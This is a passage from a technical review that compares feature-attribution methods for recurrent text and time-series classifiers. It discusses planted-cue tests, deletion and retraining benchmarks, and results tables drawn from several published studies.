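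Randomising one layer at a time, starting with the output layer, is more informative. New output weights change the gradient and removal scores, but the distance formula doesn't contain those weights, so the distance score is certain to fail this part of the test.

Passing the test proves little, since even pure noise computed from the weights would change when the weights do.

### Planting a cue

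An analyst who knows which words a network relies on can check whether a method finds them. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) describes how to set up such a test for text. The researchers add invented tokens to copies of real examples and let the tokens determine the label. These copies make the dataset 20% larger, so the network still has to learn the ordinary task.

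They use three kinds of cue. In the simplest, one token determines the label. In the second, that token counts only if another particular token is also present. In the third, the order of two tokens determines the label. For the two-token cues, they also insert one of the tokens alone into ordinary examples without changing the label, so that the network can't rely on a single token.

Two checks establish that the network uses the cue. On a test set where every example contains a cue, the network should be almost perfect, and a network trained on the original data, without cues, should do no better than chance. The bidirectional LSTMs trained with cues reached at least 99.8% on these sets, and the networks trained without cues reached 50%.

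The measure is precision, the share of the top-ranked words that belong to the cue, counting as many words as the cue contains. For the LSTMs it was:

| Method | Sentences: one token | Token in context | Ordered pair | Full reviews: one token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
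| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

Finding a single-token cue is too easy a test to distinguish these methods. When the cue has two tokens, the gradient norm's precision is about 0.5, which suggests that it typically finds one and misses the other. Gradient times input does well on short sentences, but its precision drops to 0.35 on full reviews when the cue depends on context.

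The ranking reversed on BERT, where the gradient norm scored between 0.87 and 1.00 and gradient times input never scored above 0.59. Results on BERT may therefore be a bad basis for choosing a method for an LSTM.

Switching the target from the logit to the probability made little difference to the gradient norm or gradient times input, as expected with two classes. But it lowered the precision of integrated gradients with a zero baseline from 0.99 to 0.78 for single tokens in full reviews.

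Bastings and colleagues report one training run per setting and do not test plain occlusion, so small differences in the table mean little. Testing on the network with the planted cue shows which methods suit this architecture and this kind of cue, but the network in use is a different one and may rely on something much less tidy.

For a recurrent classifier, I would change the protocol in two ways if it were mine to run.

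One check is to plant the cue in the early, middle and late parts of the sequence and report the results for each part separately, because the average can hide a method's failure to detect early cues. Another is to add a cue that acts on the gates, such as a marker meaning that everything before it no longer counts. A method that treats gates as fixed should score this marker too low.

### When the planted region is not what the network uses

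In time series, the analyst can plant a pattern in noise. *AnchorMoE* (2026) places short waves and bumps in series of 128 steps. Its four synthetic datasets differ in what competes with the true evidence. It scores only correctly classified series, which is sensible because a network that missed the pattern cannot have used it.

A network can classify a series correctly from part of the pattern. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) compared two measures of attribution quality, overlap with the planted region and a deletion test. They used eight synthetic datasets, two convolutional architectures and three attribution methods (gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion). Overlap scores were better for one class in seven of the eight datasets, and deletion scores were better for the other class in six.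 The correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.18 to 0.29.

Overlap may be low partly because a network can recognise a change of level from its edges. A faithful map would then mark only the edges and overlap poorly with the full region. Low overlap is therefore weak evidence against a method unless the network needs the whole pattern. A single invented token avoids this problem because the network can't recognise it from only part of it.

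Jang and colleagues found a similar conflict with GRUs. On one synthetic dataset, ContraLSP, which learns which readings to mask, recovered far more of the planted readings than TIMING (0.851 against 0.434 on a recall measure). But removing the readings ContraLSP ranked highest changed the prediction less than removing those TIMING ranked highest (0.158 against 0.208).

### Subtracting two numbers

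The test by Arras and colleagues leaves less doubt about the correct scores. Each step of a sequence contains two numbers, one zero and the other between 0.5 and 1. The nonzero number is in the first position at two steps and in the second position at all the others, which are filler. The network must ignore the filler and subtract the later of the two relevant numbers, $n_b$, from the earlier one, $n_a$. The correct scores are therefore $n_a$ for the earlier number, $-n_b$ for the later one and zero for the filler.

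The experiment used 50 LSTMs, each with a single hidden unit, trained on sequences of 4 to 10 steps and tested on sequences of 13 or 14. All the networks solved the task almost exactly. Gradient times input put 98.3% of its total absolute score on the two relevant steps, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) put 99.3% there. Occlusion put only 25.4% there, not much more than the 15% that an even spread would give. When the task was addition, all three methods put more than 99% on the relevant steps.

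Three-quarters of the occlusion total falls on filler steps, and removing filler leaves both relevant numbers in place, so the unfamiliar absence of a relevant number, which Arras and colleagues blame, can't be the whole explanation. A more likely cause is that every training step contains one non-zero number, so zeroing the filler creates a step unlike any the network has seen. In the subtraction task, the filler is always positive, so the LSTM could use its presence as a signal to hold its state. In the addition task, the filler can be positive or negative, so zero falls in the middle of the familiar range.

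If this is right, both methods are correct, since occlusion shows that the LSTM reacts when filler is removed and the gradient shows that the filler's exact value doesn't matter. Someone who wants to know which numbers went into the answer still needs the gradient result.

### Mixed documents and verb agreement

Poerner and colleagues designed two tests that need neither invented tokens nor human annotation. The first works on an existing classifier. They shuffled the sentences of a test set, joined them into hybrid documents of ten sentences each, and classified the hybrids. A method scores a hit if its top-ranked word comes from an original document whose true class matches the class predicted for the hybrid. The texts were Yelp reviews, with two classes, and newsgroup posts, with 20 topics.

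In the second test, a network reads the beginning of a sentence and predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. In "the link provided by the editor above", the verb must agree with "link", although "editor" is closer. A method scores a hit if it ranks the subject highest, counting only correct predictions. The networks were bidirectional in the first test and ran only forwards in the second. The hit rates, in per cent, were:

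| Method | Yelp, GRU | Yelp, LSTM | Newsgroups, GRU | Newsgroups, LSTM | Verb, GRU | Verb, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 61 | 67 | 45 | 25 | 48 | 63 |
| Gradient times input | 88 | 81 | 79 | 59 | 81 | 73 |
| Integrated gradients | 84 | 85 | 81 | 60 | 90 | 78 |
| Omission, one word | 79 | 85 | 78 | 54 | 81 | 79 |
| Omission, seven words | 92 | 91 | 79 | 77 | 76 | 66 |
| Occlusion, one word | 80 | 74 | 78 | 60 | 91 | 86 |
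| Occlusion, seven words | 92 | 93 | 78 | 74 | 64 | 63 |
| Decomposition | 79 | 92 | 75 | 77 | 84 | 86 |
| LRP | 92 | 91 | 82 | 79 | 90 | 86 |
| Random word | 69 | 70 | 20 | 22 | 27 | 27 |
| Last word | – | – | – | – | 66 | 66 |

LRP is the only method near the top in every column. Occlusion's results depend heavily on the window size. A Yelp document usually contains several words that support the predicted class, so removing seven words takes away much more of the evidence than removing one. In the verb test, one word determines the answer, and a window of seven spreads that word's effect over its neighbours. Occlusion with seven words does slightly worse on this test than always choosing the last word.

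Omission scores lower than occlusion in the verb test when each removes one word. Poerner and colleagues suggest that deleting a word damages the syntax more than replacing it with a blank vector. Their own method, LIMSSE, beats every other method in the table on newsgroups, with 85% and 83%, but falls to 62% and 67% on verbs because its short passages can't contain both a distant subject and the words around the verb.

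On Yelp, the gradient norm does worse than choosing a word at random, because it can rank a strongly negative word first in a document that the network classifies as positive.

The decomposition row provides independent evidence on the corrected state scores. The LSTM version is Murdoch and Szlam's cell formula, and the GRU version is algebraically the same as REAT, which Du and colleagues published a year later. Decomposition does well on LSTMs but less well on GRUs, where it trails LRP by 6 to 13 points. Poerner and colleagues attribute the weaker GRU results to information that travels outside the additive path. A GRU can carry such information through its candidate state.

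The Yelp results also support explaining the difference between two logits. On the GRU, gradient times input reached 92% when computed from the probability and 88% when computed from one class's logit. Like the logit difference, the probability also reflects evidence that changes the other class's logit.

Neither test has a perfect set of correct answers. A favourable review can contain a complaint, and in "few if any events in history", the word "few" is a reasonable clue to a plural verb. Both tests also evaluate only the top-ranked word, so they don't assess the rest of the map.

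### Deleting inputs in both directions

Arras and colleagues also ran a deletion test on film-review sentences, using a five-class bidirectional LSTM with 46.3% accuracy. They removed up to three words from each of 1,849 sentences of at least ten words.

For correctly classified sentences, they removed the highest-scoring words first, which should lower accuracy. For misclassified sentences, they removed the lowest-scoring words first. Since all the scores were for the true class, these words should be evidence against the right answer, and removing them should raise accuracy. The table scales the changes so that random removal is 0 and occlusion measured on the probability is 100, and repeats the subtraction results for comparison:

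| Method | Highest first | Lowest first | Subtraction: share on the right steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 35 | −18 | – |
| Gradient times input | 66 | 31 | 98.3% |
| LRP | 97 | 49 | 99.3% |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 | 49.4% |
| Occlusion, logit | 96 | 50 | 25.4% |
| Occlusion, probability | 100 | 100 | – |

Contextual decomposition splits the LSTM's final state into a part due to one word and a part due to the rest. The highest-first results have standard deviations of up to 16, so the differences among the top four methods are too small to matter.

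Occlusion was far behind in the subtraction test but ranks first here, largely because a deletion test repeats what occlusion does. If both use the same replacement and the same output, no ranking can do better on the first word removed, since occlusion has already tried every word. For this reason, Arras and colleagues used occlusion as the top of the scale. LRP's score of 97 is therefore impressive, since LRP needs only one forward and one backward pass.

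Removing the lowest-scoring words is a harder test. The gradient norm does worse than random because its lowest scores mark unimportant words instead of harmful ones. Occlusion on the logit has only half the effect of occlusion on the probability because it leaves out changes in the other four classes.

LRP's result depends on the standard rule, which gives gates no relevance. Three simple rules that instead split relevance between a gate and the signal it multiplies scored 15, −1 and −3 in the highest-first test.

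Researchers often report comprehensiveness and sufficiency, two related measures that Sarpong and Commey trace to DeYoung and colleagues. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the prediction after removing the top inputs, and sufficiency is the drop after keeping only those inputs. Keeping three words out of fifty creates a much stranger sequence than removing three, so sufficiency is more sensitive to unfamiliar inputs.

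### Removing one at a time or all together

When the analyst removes several inputs at once, their effects can cancel. Suppose four words contribute 3, −3, 1 and 1 to a logit. The first two are the most influential, but removing both leaves the logit unchanged, while removing the last two lowers it by 2. A test based on the net change would therefore give a higher score to a ranking that wrongly puts the last two words first.

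Jang and colleagues avoid this by removing inputs one at a time and adding up the size of every change:

$$
\mathrm{CPD}=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big\|F(x_k)-F(x_{k+1})\big\|_1 .
$$

Here $F$ is the vector of class probabilities and $x_k$ is the sequence after removing the $k$ inputs with the largest absolute scores. In the example, which is measured on the logit, the correct ranking now gets 6 after two removals and the worse one gets 2. A companion measure, CPP, removes the inputs with the smallest absolute scores first, so a low total is better for CPP.

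The choice of measure can reverse a result even when the scores stay the same. Jang and colleagues used integrated gradients to rank the readings behind a GRU's predictions of hospital mortality, once by absolute value and once by signed value. When they removed the top 10% of readings together, 97.4% of predictions stayed the same with the absolute ranking and 85.5% with the signed one, so the signed ranking looked better. On their cumulative measure, the absolute ranking did better, at 0.342 to 0.248.

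The choice of measure depends on the question. An analyst who wants the evidence for a class should rank inputs by signed score and measure the net fall in that class's output. The cumulative measure is suited to finding inputs that matter in either direction. Jang and colleagues warn that alternating positive and negative inputs can inflate the cumulative total, so the order should strictly follow absolute values.

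In Jang and colleagues' results, occlusion scored only 0.016 on the mortality task, although deletion tests usually favor it. The choice of replacement value may explain the low score. They describe occlusion as replacing values with zeros or uniform noise, while the test used zeros. If the occlusion scores came from noise and the dataset stores missing readings as zeros, occlusion could rank many missing readings highly, and replacing those zeros with zeros in the test would change nothing. Methods that multiply by the input avoid this problem because they give a zero reading a score of zero.

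TIMING's lead also depends on what replaces the removed readings. With 10% of the readings replaced by zeros, it beat GradSHAP, another gradient method, by 0.597 to 0.522. With average values instead of zeros, both scored 0.250.

*Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) provides a good model for deletion tests. It ranks the segments of each series once, then runs the same deletion with three replacement rules, using random and reversed rankings as controls. If a method outperforms the others under only one replacement rule, especially the one used to compute its scores, that is weak evidence that its scores are better. The analyst should also report results for each predicted class separately, since a replacement can itself look like evidence for one class.

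### Retraining without the important words

A network may react badly to deleted words simply because it never saw such inputs in training, and retraining rules out this explanation. In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) mask the highest-scoring 10% of words in every text, train a new network on the masked texts, compute new scores and mask another 10%, repeating the process until every word is masked. A good method should make accuracy fall faster than random masking does.

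Recomputing the scores matters when words are redundant. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", a network may use only "great". Once that word is masked, a network trained on the masked text has to use "liked", and a faithful method will then identify "liked" as important.

They tested bidirectional LSTMs with attention, which can look back at every hidden state, so the results may not carry over fully to classifiers that use only the final one. On their scale, 0 matches random masking and 100 means that accuracy drops at once to its level with everything masked:

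| Task | Attention | Gradient norm | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 15.7 | 7.6 | 28.0 | 37.8 |
| Full film reviews | 29.8 | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 |
| Logical relation of two sentences | 36.5 | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 66.5 | 57.4 | 33.7 | 11.4 |
| Synthetic questions (bAbI-3) | 77.7 | 73.0 | 53.9 | 25.9 |

Integrated gradients rank first on both sentiment tasks and last on the other three. Madsen and colleagues conclude that no general recommendation is possible and that developers need to test the methods on their own task and model.

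The test may cause part of the reversal. If a method masks "bad" in negative reviews because it supports the negative class, any remaining "bad" signals a positive review. The masking then leaks the label, and the new network can stay accurate even though the method found the right words. Madsen and colleagues note that leakage can make a method look worse than it is, but not better. Leakage probably hurts signed scores most, since the gradient norm can mask "bad" in both classes.

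Retraining also produces a different network each round, so the result applies to the architecture and dataset rather than to the classifier in use. AnchorMoE's test on real data has the same limitation because it trains a separate evaluator on the top 20% of time steps. This can show that those steps contain useful information, but not that the original network used it.

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) offers a compromise. It trains the model on partly masked texts, as Hase and colleagues do, then runs the recursive test on that one model without further retraining. It also argues that occlusion scores are valid only for models trained this way. This claim is too strong, because an occlusion score still correctly measures how a particular network responded.

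### Several networks

Two networks with equal accuracy can give different test results. Across the 50 LSTMs in the subtraction test, the share that occlusion put on the right steps had a standard deviation of 16.8 points. Madsen and colleagues trained five networks per setting. For gradient times input on bAbI-3, their 95% confidence interval ran from about 30 to 65, so a single training run could have put that method almost anywhere in the ranking.

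Training five networks is usually practical for a small recurrent classifier. The classifier in use should be one of them, and the analyst should report each network's result along with the average. If one method does best on all five, the choice is easy. If the best method changes from seed to seed, the result for the classifier in use matters most, but the analyst should check it on more test sequences before relying on it.

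### Adding the distance score

None of these comparisons includes the distance score. An analyst who adds it should also run the class-weighted increment, REAT and the last-word control, to tell whether it fails because it ignores the class, ignores forgetting or favours late positions.

The lowest-first deletion test needs to change because it requires scores for the true class of a misclassified sequence, and the distance score can't be computed for a chosen class. The analyst can instead remove the highest-scoring words from misclassified sequences and check whether the wrong prediction weakens.

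The subtraction task would show that the distance score can get signs wrong. Suppose an ideal network's state equals its running answer, and the first number is 0.9 and the second is 0.6. The state goes from 0 to 0.9 and then to 0.3. Its distance to the final value goes from 0.3 to 0.6 and then to 0, so the distance scores before normalisation are −0.3 and 0.6. The correct scores are 0.9 and −0.6. The distance score assigns all the attribution to the right steps but gets both signs wrong, so the analyst should measure signs as well as positions.

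A planted token can test how the scores handle forgetting. The token makes the label positive only if it appears in the last 20 steps, and the sequences vary in length. A network that runs only forwards has no information about how soon a sequence will end, so it has to store the token when it appears and discard it 20 steps later. If the token appears twice, once early and once near the end, removing the early one would leave the prediction unchanged, but the distance score would probably be about equal for both, as in Network 1.
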